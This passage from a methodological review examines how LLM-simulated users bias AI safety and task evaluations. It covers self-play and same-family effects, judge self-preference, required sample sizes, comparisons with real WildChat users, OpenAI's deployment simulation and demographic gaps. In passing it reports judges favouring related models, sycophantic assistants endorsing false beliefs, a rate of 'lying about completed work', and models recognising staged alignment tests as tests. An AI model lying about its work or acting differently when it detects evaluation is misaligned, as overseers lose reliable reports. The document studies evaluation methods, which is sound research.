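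Bodhwani and colleagues take this to mean that affinity between related users and assistants doesn't account for the ranking. However, each correlation compares the judge's scores with task results from the same user's conversations. If a Claude user made tasks easier for Claude assistants, those assistants would complete more tasks and get higher marks from the judge, so the two rankings would still agree. Estimating $\gamma$ would require comparing each assistant's success rates with the two users.

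The correlation is also insensitive to small biases because the assistants varied so much in ability. Their success rates ran from 28% to 87%, so a bonus of a few points for the Claude models would barely change the ranking. The same bonus could matter a great deal between similar models, which developers usually have to choose between. When two assistants' success rates differed by less than 10 points, the main judge preferred the less successful one 31% of the time, compared with 0.9% for pairs further apart.

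A smaller trial tested only Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the assistant, in 12 configurations, some deliberately weakened by limits on the length of replies or conversations. On average, they completed 32% of tasks when Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the user and 21% when GPT-5.4 did. Bodhwani and colleagues describe GPT-5.4 as the harsher user, but part of the 11-point difference could also come from an advantage in self-play. The trial can't separate these effects because it didn't include a second assistant model.

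In their more detailed results on judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 graded the same transcripts from 1 to 7. The Claude judge was more generous overall, and the gap between the judges was 0.75 points wider for Claude assistants than for other assistants. With an older pair of judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4, the gap was 0.67 points wider.

Bodhwani and colleagues call this self-preference by the Claude judge, but the GPT judge may have contributed. Compared with a ranking by completed tasks, the GPT judge placed all six Claude versions lower, by five places on average, and the Claude judge placed them about two places lower. Both judges put the three GPT versions at the top, although these came 3rd, 7th and 9th by completed tasks. Whichever judge caused it, a disagreement this large could produce a family effect like Claw-Eval's when the judge changes along with the model playing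 the user.

### What happens when the outcome is safety

Results from task tests may not carry over to safety tests, because two related models' shared habit of leaving things out could lower a task score but raise a safety score. In Claw-Eval, the scenario settles in advance what the assistant needs to find out, so a user who leaves something out makes the task harder. In a safety test, the omission may make the test easier. If the simulated father never uses a kitchen spoon, for example, the assistant can't be faulted for not asking about it.

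*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) measured outcomes much closer to safety. The benchmark covers 809 behaviours, some desirable, such as encouraging a user's relationships with other people, and others harmful, such as encouraging dependence on the chatbot. Ten assistants had a total of 48,540 conversations, each up to six turns long, with simulated teenagers and adults. They showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant conversations and avoided the harmful one in 53.1%.

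Archiwaranguprok and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to play every user. They chose it by comparing six candidates on ten scenarios. Five experts rated how realistic each user seemed, without knowing which model played it. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.42 standard deviations above average, and the runner-up, Grok 4.3, scored 0.04. Sixty conversations is a small sample, but few developers or researchers describe any such test before choosing a simulated user.

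Ten experts also checked the chosen user in the full test. They read 86 conversations and rated 81.4% of them somewhat or very realistic. They judged that the user put significant or extreme pressure on the assistant in 70.9%. To keep conversations comparable, each scenario included instructions for the user to do particular things at particular turns, such as reveal a key fact or challenge the last reply. Repeated conversations differed on whether they covered the scenario's objectives in 18.9% of comparisons without these instructions and 6.1% with them.

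These checks would catch an implausible or timid user, but they are poorly suited to finding a shared blind spot. An expert reading a transcript can tell whether a message sounds like something a person would write, but it is much harder to notice messages that people would write and the simulated user never does. For example, every conversation with a father holding a measuring syringe may be realistic, so nothing in them would alert the expert to the missing messages.

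Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 were among the ten assistants, so the test included one case of self-play and one other same-family pairing. GPT-5.6 Luna was both an assistant and the judge. Claude models also helped write the grading criteria. Opus 5 drafted the list of behaviours, and Sonnet 5 wrote rules for interpreting them. Because the same model played the user for all ten assistants, we can't tell from the scores whether the Claude assistants benefited from being paired with a Claude user.

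The preliminary trial by Liao and colleagues, which tested companion chatbots for harmful behaviour, can be used to estimate $\gamma$. It tested Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, each with itself and with the other as the user. Their safety scores give a $\gamma$ of −2.3 points, so self-play made them look slightly less safe.

The same trial allows a comparison without self-play, with the older models Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini as the users, which gives a $\gamma$ of about −1.2 points. Neither estimate is evidence that related users inflate safety scores.

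A third comparison strongly suggests the opposite. When GPT-4o mini replaces Luna as both assistant and user, paired with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the formula gives a self-play advantage of 15.7 points. Most of this probably comes from the formula's assumption that a harder user lowers every assistant's score by the same amount. Replacing the GPT-4o mini user with the Gemini one raised the failure rates of the two stronger assistants by about 3 points each, but raised GPT-4o mini's by almost 35.

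Comparing the odds of failure instead of the percentages partly adjusts for this difference in strength. The odds were about half as high when Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-4o mini each faced itself as when they faced each other. With 130 scenarios per pairing, this difference could still be due to chance, but it leaves open the possibility that weak assistants benefit from self-play while strong ones don't.

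### How many conversations would settle it

The precision of these estimates depends on the number of conversations in each pairing. Suppose a tester runs two assistants against two users, with $n$ independent conversations in each of the four cells and a failure rate of about $p$ in all of them. Each cell's score then has a variance of $p(1-p)/n$. Since $\gamma$ is half of a sum and difference of four such scores, its variance is one quarter of four times that amount, and its standard error is

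$$\text{SE}(\gamma) = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The next table applies the same reasoning to the experiments that report percentages, adjusted for the three-by-three designs and the different failure rates in each cell. An estimate usually has to be about two standard errors from zero before chance is an unlikely explanation.

| Experiment | Tasks or conversations per pairing | $\gamma$, in points | Approximate standard error |
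|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, user and judge changed together | 38 | +3.1 | 5.6 |
| Chen and colleagues, related models | 100 | +0.3 | 3.3 |
| Chuang and colleagues, self-play | 510 | −3.0 | 1.9 |
| Liao and colleagues, self-play between two strong models | 130 | −2.3 | 2.0 |
| Liao and colleagues, related models | 130 | −1.2 | 1.5 |

None of the five results is as much as two standard errors from zero, but they don't rule out an effect large enough to matter. The result from Chen and colleagues, for example, is compatible with an effect anywhere from about −6 to +7 points.

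The standard errors are rough. These experiments used the same scenarios in every pairing, so some of the variation between scenarios cancels out, which would make the true errors smaller. But the 510 conversations per pairing in the PayPal test came from only 51 scenarios, each run ten times. Ten runs of one scenario provide less information than ten different scenarios would, which would make the true errors larger.

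A tester planning a new experiment would want a good chance of detecting a real effect. For an 80% chance at the usual 5% significance level, the effect has to be about 2.8 times the standard error. With a failure rate of 10%, detecting a family effect of 3 points therefore takes

$$n \approx \frac{2.8^2 \times 0.10 \times 0.90}{0.03^2} \approx 780$$

independent conversations in each cell, or about 3,100 in total. With 160 per cell, the size of Anthropic's influence-operations suite, the smallest effect the tester could reliably detect would be about 6.6 points. The 181 scenarios in Anthropic's Petri 2.0 comparison would bring that down only to 6.2 points for a single pair of assistants, though combining several assistants from each family would help.

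Repeated scenarios make the requirement stricter. Anthropic's 160 conversations come from 16 scenarios with ten conversations each. If the effect of changing the user has a correlation of 0.2 between conversations from the same scenario, the 160 provide only as much information as about 57 independent ones, and the smallest detectable effect would be about 11 points. Writing more scenarios would help a tester more than running the same ones more often.

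Simulating 3,100 conversations would cost a few hundred dollars at most, even with a more expensive model in the user role. This assumes prices similar to those in Chen and colleagues' original twelve-model comparison, which ran 490 scenarios for each model. They put the price of simulating those nearly 5,900 conversations at about $300, though they ran two of the models on their own hardware and didn't count the judge.

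ImpactBench already includes half of a suitable experiment, with Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 as assistants and Claude Sonnet 5 as the user for both. If Archiwaranguprok and colleagues ran those two assistants again with Grok 4.3 as the user, the second most realistic in their trial, the assistants and the users would each come from two developers, and no model would play both roles. The judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, is unrelated to all four models.

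Each cell would contain 4,854 conversations. At the benchmark's overall failure rate of about 38%, that would be enough to detect a family effect of 2 percentage points if every conversation were independent. If all six conversations about one behaviour counted as a single observation, the smallest detectable effect would be nearer 5 points.

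## Comparisons with records of human conversations

A crossed design compares simulated users only with one another, so it can't show how much they all differ from people. Researchers can measure that difference with records of real conversations. They take a recorded conversation between a person and a chatbot up to the end of one of the chatbot's replies, ask a model to write the user's next message, and compare it with the message the person wrote.

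Because the person and the model respond to the same history, any difference between their messages comes from that one turn, before errors can build up over a longer conversation. If the frightened father's conversation were in such a record, the researcher would stop it where the assistant asks about other medicines and have the model write the father's reply. The model might mention the cold syrup when the father did not. One pair would prove little, since another father might have mentioned it too, but thousands of pairs would show how often people leave out a fact and how often models do.

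Most of these studies use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models and agreed to have their chats released. The assistant in WildChat is therefore a GPT model, so only simulators from OpenAI belong to the same family.

### Style, and knowing when to stop

In *Real or Robotic?*, which established the method, Ivey, Kumar and colleagues (2024) had nine models write the user's second message in 2,000 English conversations. Because the wording of the prompt might matter, twelve people wrote 50 prompts for the task. The researchers compared the simulated messages with the human ones on 21 measures, such as length, punctuation, politeness and topic. All nine models resembled people only weakly, and changing the prompt made more difference than changing the model.

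Some of that weak resemblance arises because people are hard to predict. When another twelve people tried the same task, they matched the original users' vocabulary, meaning and style no better than the models did, and came closer only in sentence structure. A simulated message can therefore differ from the real one and still be something a person would write.

The models were much worse at predicting when a conversation would end than the human volunteers, who did better than chance. Every model did worse than chance. The models continued the conversation between 87.1% and 98.6% of the time, although most WildChat conversations are short.

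None of the nine models came from OpenAI, so every pairing was cross-family. The simulators' tendency to keep going is therefore a general error of simulators. Ivey and colleagues also found that simulators matched people better when the person's opening message resembled the model's own style. A test population of these simulators will represent people who write like chatbots better than people who write tersely or carelessly.

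### Pushback after agreement and disagreement

A simulated user can sound human and still react to the wrong things. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examined WildChat conversations in which the user stated a position and the assistant then clearly challenged it (855 cases) or endorsed it (922 cases). Simulators wrote the user's next message from the same point in each conversation. A judge model labelled every message without being told whether a person or a model had written it. A message counted as pushback if it doubted, disputed or rejected what the assistant said, or insisted on the user's original position.

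Among people who replied, 20.5% pushed back when the assistant had disagreed with them and 8.2% when it had agreed. GPT-6 Luna, the main simulator, pushed back more often than people did, and at the same rate (27.1%) in both cases.

Huang measures this with the stance gap $D$. Let $\Delta$ be the increase in pushback when the assistant challenges the user instead of endorsing them:

$$\Delta = P(\text{pushback} \mid \text{challenge}) - P(\text{pushback} \mid \text{endorsement})$$

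$$D = \Delta_{\text{sim}} - \Delta_{\text{real}}$$

A negative $D$ means the simulator is less sensitive to disagreement than people are. If a simulator pushes back ten percentage points more often than people do after both challenges and endorsements, the excess cancels and $D$ is zero. $D$ therefore reflects what a simulated user objects to, independent of how often it objects overall. The rates below are percentages, and $D$ is in percentage points.

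| Who writes the next message | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20.5 | 8.2 | |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1 | 27.1 | −12 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8 | 25.6 | −4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0 | 33.0 | +5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4 | 23.6 | +8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5 | 7.1 | −5 |

Huang calculated each $D$ from people's replies in the same conversations that the simulator continued. Luna's 95% interval is −17 to −8 points. Sol's is −8 to +1, so Sol may be about as sensitive to disagreement as people are. Sonnet and Opus also come close on sensitivity, but they push back more than twice as often as people do. The Claude models wrote messages for only about 200 conversations, so their figures are rough.

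Some of Luna's missing pushback was worded as clarification. Luna replied that the assistant had misread the request ("I meant ...") after 21.2% of challenges, compared with 5.7% for people. An AI reader checked 40 of these messages and judged about half to be reworded insistence. Counting 30% to 50% of them as pushback brings $D$ to between −8 and −5 points.

### A user who knows too much

Luna's pushback depended mainly on whether the assistant was right. A judge model rated each of the assistant's challenges, and each user claim the assistant had endorsed, as correct or mistaken. The figures are the percentages of replies that contained pushback.

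| What the assistant did | People | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Challenged the user correctly | 19.3 | 21.1 |
| Challenged the user mistakenly | 23.8 | 48.8 |
| Endorsed a correct claim | 7.2 | 16.2 |
| Endorsed a mistaken claim | 12.2 | 58.1 |

In one conversation, a user argued that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user then restated the argument. Luna, writing as the same user, objected that the argument was flawed, correcting the claim it was supposed to hold. The AI reader found that Luna did this in 10 of 20 such conversations, whereas none of the real users corrected themselves.

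GPT-6.1 Sol, a relative of Luna, judged whether each challenge was correct. The two models may tend to judge the same claims true, so Luna could appear to track the truth when it was only agreeing with the judge. Huang had Claude Opus 5.5 relabel about 150 of the challenges, and Luna still pushed back more on mistaken challenges (50%) than on correct ones (25%). However, the two judges agreed only moderately, and with the new labels people also pushed back more on mistaken challenges (27%) than on correct ones (14%).

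Luna put about as much pressure on the assistant as people did when the assistant had correctly challenged the user, but twice as much when the assistant was wrong. An assistant that gives way when it is wrong is accepting a correction, so a judge in a sycophancy test who counts every reversal as a failure would wrongly penalize it.

The opposite error, which makes an assistant look safer, occurs after the assistant has already been sycophantic, for example by endorsing a user's false belief. Among people who reply, 88% carry on without objecting, and the conversation builds on the mistake. When Luna plays the user, it does this only 42% of the time. In the other 58%, it points out the error, which gives the assistant a chance to recover that most people would not give it. A simulated user that doubted its own delusion would also break the cycle of validation that Weilnhammer and colleagues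 describe.

A safety tester's brief usually tells the simulated user what to believe, while Huang's simulators had only the conversation so far. A similar instruction partly helped. When Huang told Luna to use only what the user had shown and to react to whether the assistant agreed, its pushback after mistaken endorsements fell from 56.6% to 41.3%, but its pushback after mistaken challenges barely changed, from 53.7% to 52.0%. Showing Luna examples of real users' replies brought its overall pushback rate closer to people's but left it just as insensitive to disagreement.

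The findings are limited by the choice of challenges, which were unusually blunt. In a random sample of 50 ordinary challenges, people pushed back only 8% to 10% of the time. The result also depends somewhat on the judge of pushback. When two Claude models rejudged 100 conversations each, one of them put Luna's $D$ at +2 points instead of well below zero.

The study provides only half of the crossed design needed to test for a family effect, because GPT and Claude models both play the user but the assistant is always a GPT model. If related models went easy on each other, the two GPT simulators should have objected less than people did, but they objected more. Sonnet and Opus objected more still, which a family effect could explain, but Haiku objected less than either GPT model. Without conversations in which people talked to Claude, we can't tell whether Sonnet and Opus object more to GPT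 assistants in particular or to all assistants. Insensitivity to disagreement isn't a family trait either, since Sol did much better than Luna. Both GPT models, Sonnet and Opus all tended to check facts, so this looks like a general simulator error.

### Whole conversations from a short summary

In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) reran whole conversations to show how a simulated user paces a conversation and how much it reveals by the end, which comparing single messages can't show. Their framework, realsim, contains about 1,000 real dialogues from WildChat and a similar collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, in 16 domains such as mental health, travel and job applications. A model summarised each user's task in under 20 words, and seven simulators then attempted the same task with GPT-4o mini as the assistant.

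The study compared the two sets of conversations on eight dimensions: what users wanted, the feedback they gave, their emotions, what they disclosed about themselves, what they knew, and the length, language and errors of their messages. It compared distributions across many conversations rather than rating how realistic each one looked, which makes it better suited to finding messages that people write and simulators don't.

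The next table gives some of the results. Each prompted model played both a generic "human user" and a persona tailored to the task, such as an adult newly diagnosed with diabetes. A distance of 0 means the simulated distribution matches the human one, and larger distances mean a worse match.

| User | Words per conversation | Distance in feedback | Distance in personal disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
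| People | 150 | | |
| UserLM, trained on users' messages | 90 | 6.7 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4o mini, generic | 418 | 45.4 | 49.6 |
| GPT-4o mini, tailored | 524 | 45.3 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5.2, generic | 659 | 27.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.2, tailored | 2,102 | 27.3 | 91.5 |
| Gemma 3, generic | 309 | 27.6 | 57.9 |
| Gemma 3, tailored | 412 | 25.4 | 89.0 |

The prompted models praised the assistant far more than people did and volunteered more about their relationships, past and plans. Liu and colleagues conclude that tests with such users may be too optimistic. Tailored personas made the excessive disclosure worse for all three models. Safety tests nearly always use such personas, and a simulated user given a life story seems likely to reveal it. In the father's case, the assistant would then learn about the syrup without asking.

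A short summary also loses most of the details a person gives in a conversation. One real user asked for help with a clinical case and described the patient's vital signs, five-day cough, and crackling sounds in the right lung. From the summary of that task, UserLM generated a case about a 13-year-old boy having a panic attack. Both are requests for a diagnosis, but they test an assistant's knowledge of different conditions. For job applications, people mostly asked the chatbot to write or edit something, whereas GPT-4o mini asked how to do it.

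Realsim also includes a case of self-play, because GPT-4o mini was always the assistant and sometimes played the user too. As a user, it gave feedback that was much further from people's than the other prompted models' feedback was. Feedback from GPT-5.2, a related model, was about as far from people's as feedback from Google's Gemma 3. This resembles the result from *EIBench*, where models did much better with themselves as the user, but Qwen models gained nothing when a related model was the user. However, GPT-4o mini may praise every assistant, and realsim had no second assistant to check this with.

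### Training a model to write as users do

UserLM, the closest match in most of realsim's comparisons, comes from Naous and colleagues. They took a Llama model that had not been trained as an assistant and trained it to predict the user's messages in nearly 344,000 WildChat conversations. GPT-4o's success rate on mathematics and coding tasks was about 17 points lower when UserLM played the user than when a prompted GPT-4o did.

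Two of their other tests show implicit cooperation directly. In one, the user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant claimed not to know the answer and asked the user for it. GPT-4o, playing the user, fell back into the role of an assistant and offered an answer in 61% of cases, compared with 6% for UserLM. A Llama assistant model playing the user offered an answer in 37% of cases, so this behaviour is not specific to GPT. In the other test, the assistant couldn't answer the user's question and suggested a different topic. GPT-4o dropped its original question in 29% of cases and UserLM in 5%.

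GPT-4o's lower success rate with UserLM isn't necessarily a more accurate estimate of its success with real people, because nobody measured how often it succeeds with them on the same 65 tasks. UserLM conveyed 76.7% of the task information, compared with 84.7% for GPT-4o as the simulated user. UserLM also added its own demands in 43.8% of conversations, such as forbidding a built-in function, which could have made some tasks harder than intended.

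The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using the same model family for both roles either. GPT-4o scored 74.6% with itself as the user and 73.2% with GPT-4o mini, so switching to another model from the same family changed little. UserLM differs from both in its model family and in its training on human conversations. A prompted Llama or Claude model in the user role would have helped separate the effects of these two differences, but the experiment didn't include one.

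UserLM has faults too. In realsim, its vocabulary was much narrower than people's, and it failed to mention former clients and colleagues when asking for help with a job application. Some of its advantage may come from having been trained on WildChat, which supplied part of realsim's data.

### Customers who lose interest

Most simulated users have a goal that the tester assigned, so they never have to decide whether they want it. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) studies people who had to make that decision, using 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and parents in China who were considering a matchmaking service for their adult children. Payment records show that 793 of the parents bought it. Chen argues that studies with recruited people, which also find simulators too cooperative, can't detect simulated customers' failure to turn down a purchase, because someone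 paid to book a flight never really decides against it.

Simulators received the parent's profile and the real conversation up to a certain point, and wrote the next message. A model then rated the real and simulated messages on a scale from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). With Claude as the simulator, eventual buyers' simulated messages scored only 0.09 higher on average than their real ones, while those of people who never bought scored 0.40 higher. In one case, the real parent wrote "Busy" and the simulated parent asked "How much?" The people who never bought resisted in 25.1% of their real messages and 13.5% of the simulated ones, and seemed to be weighing a purchase in 21.9% of the real messages and 40.1% of the simulated ones.

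Using DeepSeek as the simulator gave almost the same errors as using Claude, 0.10 for buyers and 0.43 for non-buyers. Claude and DeepSeek can't both belong to the sales agent's model family, so a shared family is unlikely to explain the errors. Chen attributes the problem to training that rewards models for being engaged and helpful.

Chen found that telling the simulator it could be bored, impatient or uninterested reduced the average error from 0.24 to −0.04 by making the simulator more resistant overall. Its figures were now 0.19 too low for eventual buyers and still 0.10 too high for the others. A tester who checked only the average would have missed that the difference between the groups had barely changed.

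Simulated users can make an assistant look either more or less safe than it is, depending on what the test measures. After a sales pitch, simulated customers considered buying 75% of the time and real ones 45%. A manipulation test that used these simulated customers would therefore overstate how persuasive, and so how dangerous, the agent is. The error makes the assistant look safer when the danger is that the user will leave the conversation. For example, a real father who is told to wait before giving a dose may close the window and give it anyway, while a simulated one will probably ask another question, which gives the assistant another chance to explain the risk.

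### Real messages and new replies

The studies above keep the assistant's replies and replace the person. OpenAI does the reverse in a method it calls deployment simulation, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. OpenAI samples user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, keeps each conversation up to and including the sampled message, and has the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model grades the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI uses the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after release, and can later check the forecast against real traffic.

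People wrote all the user messages, so neither general errors in simulating users nor a shared model family between user and assistant can affect the result. The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, was related to the models it graded, so blind spots it shared with them still could. OpenAI used the same grader before and after release, so any failures it consistently missed would be absent from both the forecast and the outcome.

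Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results, and also applied the method to earlier releases. Across three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The method predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, while OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts, predicted 7. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7.

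Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model, partly because many rates hardly did. Some errors were large. OpenAI predicted that 10.6 replies per 100,000 would encourage emotional reliance, but the actual rate was 32.1. For replies that reinforced delusional or manic beliefs, it predicted 3.1 and the actual rate was 5.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to technical differences between the test system and the live one, so the low forecasts may not be due to the tendency of these harms to build up over a long conversation.

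OpenAI used the method again for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. OpenAI forecast about as much disallowed content as with GPT-5.5, with significant changes in only two categories. Disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and disallowed replies about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI tested many categories at a 10% significance level without correcting for the number of categories, so one of these changes could be due to chance.

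The median error in that report was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour such as lying about completed work. OpenAI obtained these figures by simulating GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own conversations and comparing the results with what GPT-5.5 had done. They therefore measure how faithfully the test system reproduces the live one, which is only part of the error in a forecast, and not how accurate the GPT-5.6 forecasts proved to be. OpenAI had also changed its procedure too much to check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5.

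The same document has scores from adversarial simulated users, so the two methods can be compared. On both measures, GPT-5.6 Sol handled mental health better than GPT-5.5, but the improvement was much larger with simulated users. Unacceptable replies fell from 18% to 0.9% in the simulated conversations, and by about 40% from an already tiny rate on ordinary traffic. OpenAI's choice of difficult cases for the simulated conversations may explain much of the difference.

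### The conversation that would have gone differently

Deployment simulation generates only one new reply, and the old model wrote all the assistant's earlier ones. Suppose the old assistant told the father to go ahead with the dose, he wrote back, "ok done, how long till it works", and the new assistant must answer that message. The test doesn't measure whether the new assistant would have asked about the syrup two replies earlier, or whether that question would have annoyed him into leaving. Because the simulation also ends before anyone answers the new reply, it could miss a model that flatters users slightly more in every reply and fosters dependence over 30 replies, without any one of them looking unacceptable.

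Williams and colleagues measured part of this problem. They had GPT-5.4 continue conversations that people had held with GPT-5.2 and others that people had held with GPT-5.4 itself. The difference between the two sets of results shows how much the older model's histories distort a forecast. In the worst category, the rates differed by a factor of about 2.5. That difference includes the effect of ordinary changes in what people asked about, so the effect of the old replies may be smaller. GPT-5.4 is also a close successor to GPT-5.2, and a model that behaved very differently would lead people into conversations that the old records don't contain.

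Reusing the rest of the recorded conversation would not solve this. When *TurnFlow* replayed user messages from a conversation with a different assistant, about half of the results reversed. Continuing for several turns would again require a simulated user. OpenAI tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in its forecasts.

Models rarely recognise the method as a test, which is an advantage over simulated users. Asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of the simulated deployment as tests. For exam questions, coding benchmarks and staged alignment scenarios, the figure was at least 98.9%. Williams and colleagues didn't report a figure for OpenAI's conversations with simulated users.

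Outside researchers can run a version of this on WildChat. On 100,000 of its conversations, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 on OpenAI's own recent data. They were right about which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An independent tester could use the forecasts to spot large differences between models but not small ones.

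### Who and what the records leave out

People who let researchers publish their chats in exchange for free access are not typical users, and they may avoid the subjects that safety tests are about. About half of the turns in WildChat are in English, with Chinese and Russian the next most common languages. Liu and colleagues used only English conversations from the part of WildChat that excludes toxic content. OpenAI's records are much larger and more recent, but they exclude business customers, conversations with attached files, and people who don't allow the use of their data. They also exclude ChatGPT's Temporary Chats, which someone in a crisis might well use to avoid leaving a trace.

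The simulators may also have been trained on the test material, because WildChat is public. None of the simulated messages that Huang checked reproduced the real one, which makes simple memorisation unlikely, but a model could still have learned the general habits of WildChat users. If so, it would look more human in these comparisons than when it plays people unlike those users, and the gaps between simulators and people would be larger than these studies report.

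Records also end without an explanation when a person stops typing, so they don't show whether a father got his answer or gave up in anger. Huang's main result covers only people who replied. In a sample of 300 conversations that included those who left, people left slightly more often after a challenge and Luna slightly more often after an endorsement, which widened the stance gap from −12 to −17 points. Chen's comparisons use only messages that customers sent, so they measure fading interest but not when customers leave.

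Dangerous conversations are too rare for most records to contain many of them. OpenAI's graders found unsafe assistance with self-harm in 3.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies. At that rate, a sample the size of OpenAI's WildChat test would contain about four such failures, and a tester would need 2.7 million replies to find 100. OpenAI says its method is limited to behaviour that occurs at least about once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

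## Comparisons with live participants and clinicians

To learn how a test of a new assistant would have ended with a person as the user, researchers recruit people, give them the simulated user's brief and have them talk to the same assistant. Records of old conversations can't show this. The experiments discussed here cover shopping, travel, tutoring, writing and quiz questions. For conversations about suicide, researchers have instead asked clinicians to review simulated users.

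### Three standards for a simulated user

Someone who calls a simulated user realistic may mean that it sounds human, that it ranks assistants in the same order as people would, or that assistants fail as often with it as with people. Let $F_a$ be assistant $a$'s failure rate with people and $\hat F_a$ its failure rate with the simulated user. The ranking standard requires that

$$\hat F_a < \hat F_b \quad \text{whenever} \quad F_a < F_b$$

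and the failure-rate standard requires that $\hat F_a = F_a$ for every assistant. A simulated user that meets the failure-rate standard also gives the right ranking, but one that gives the right ranking may have every rate wrong. Sounding human guarantees neither.

Suppose assistant A fails 8% of real fathers and assistant B fails 12%. A simulated father who types in lower case and misspells words, but usually mentions the cold syrup, might produce failure rates of 3% and 5%. He sounds human and ranks the assistants correctly, but he makes both look much safer than they are. A simulated father whose messages are stiff and wordy, but who forgets to mention the syrup as often as real fathers do, could reproduce both real failure rates.

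A family effect can also change the ranking. If the first simulated father is from the same model family as B, and this lowers B's failure rate by another 3 points, B scores 2% and overtakes A. The correct ranking is enough for a tester choosing between two assistants, but a developer deciding whether one assistant is safe enough to release needs an accurate failure rate.

### Shoppers in four countries

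Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, compared a self-play test with one in which people played the user. They used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an assistant handles customers' requests by changing records in a database. The assistant succeeds if the final records are correct and it has told the customer everything required. GPT-4o played the assistant throughout and the simulated user in the comparison with people.

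The researchers first ran the benchmark's retail tasks five times in self-play. They then chose 18 tasks, three from each of six difficulty levels based on the number of successful runs, from zero to five. They recruited about 40 people for each of nine groups in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, although one group had only 22. Each person attempted four of the tasks.

To measure how far the simulated results were from the human ones, Seshadri and colleagues adapted a statistic called expected calibration error:

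$$\text{ECE} = \sum_i w_i \left| s_i^{\text{people}} - s_i^{\text{sim}} \right|$$

Here $s_i$ is the success rate at difficulty level $i$, and $w_i$ is the share of human conversations at that level. Errors in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling.

Overall success rates were fairly close, at 50.0% in self-play and 45.2% with American participants, but the calibration error was 15.1 percentage points. The assistant never succeeded on the hardest tasks in self-play, but it did with 30.8% of American participants. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time in self-play, it succeeded with only 39.0% of American participants.

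Some of this error probably comes from how the researchers sorted the tasks. A task that succeeds 20% of the time in self-play has about a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row, which would put it in the hardest level. A second set of self-play runs would then also do better than 0%. The levels were unstable, since 11 of the 18 tasks changed level after a small change to the simulated user's instructions.

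Accuracy varied between groups of people. The table covers participants aged 18 to 34, the only age group recruited in every country. The last column shows how far the self-play success rate of 50.0% exceeded each group's.

| Group | Success rate (%) | Calibration error (points) | Overstatement by self-play (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2 | 13.0 | 0.8 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0 | 18.9 | 9.0 |
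| India | 46.2 | 18.9 | 3.8 |
| Kenya | 43.5 | 15.6 | 6.5 |
| Nigeria | 43.7 | 17.6 | 6.3 |

The differences between countries were not statistically significant, but the difference between the two American dialects was, even after allowing for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people over 55, with success rates of 52.1% for speakers of Standard American English and 33.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. All the Standard American English speakers in the study were White and all the African American Vernacular English speakers were Black, so dialect may not be the only cause. The calibration errors are also rough estimates, since chance adds several points to them in a group of 40 people.

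A safety score from this simulated user would therefore be least accurate for people whom the assistant already serves badly. The problem would be hard to see in the transcripts because the simulated user's messages were about as long as people's, at 13.4 words compared with averages of 11 to 15. However, the simulated user asked questions about twice as often as people did and was about twice as polite.

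Failed conversations with human and simulated users also had different causes. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 of each and attributed 62.2% of the human failures to the user alone, compared with 40.0% of the simulated ones. People misunderstood instructions, left things ambiguous or did only part of what the task required, like the frightened father who answers half a question.

### Does self-play make GPT-4o look better?

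Seshadri and colleagues also ran all 115 retail tasks with four models as the user. GPT-4o was the assistant each time, and each user model completed three runs.

| Simulated user | Average success rate (%) | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.8 | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0 | 3.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.3 | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9 | 3.5 |

The largest difference, 8.9 points, is between two versions of Claude, neither related to the assistant. Sonnet 4.5 may be better at playing a customer, or it may have seen τ-bench's tasks in training. The researchers couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

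They suggest that a closer match between user and assistant may make results more stable, because GPT-4o's score varied less when it also played the user than when Sonnet 3.7 did. Three runs are too few to show this, since a difference in spread this large would occur about one time in four even if the two users were equally variable. The score was also nearly as stable when the user was Kimi, which, like Sonnet, is unrelated to GPT-4o. A more stable score isn't necessarily more accurate, because the same error can recur in every run.

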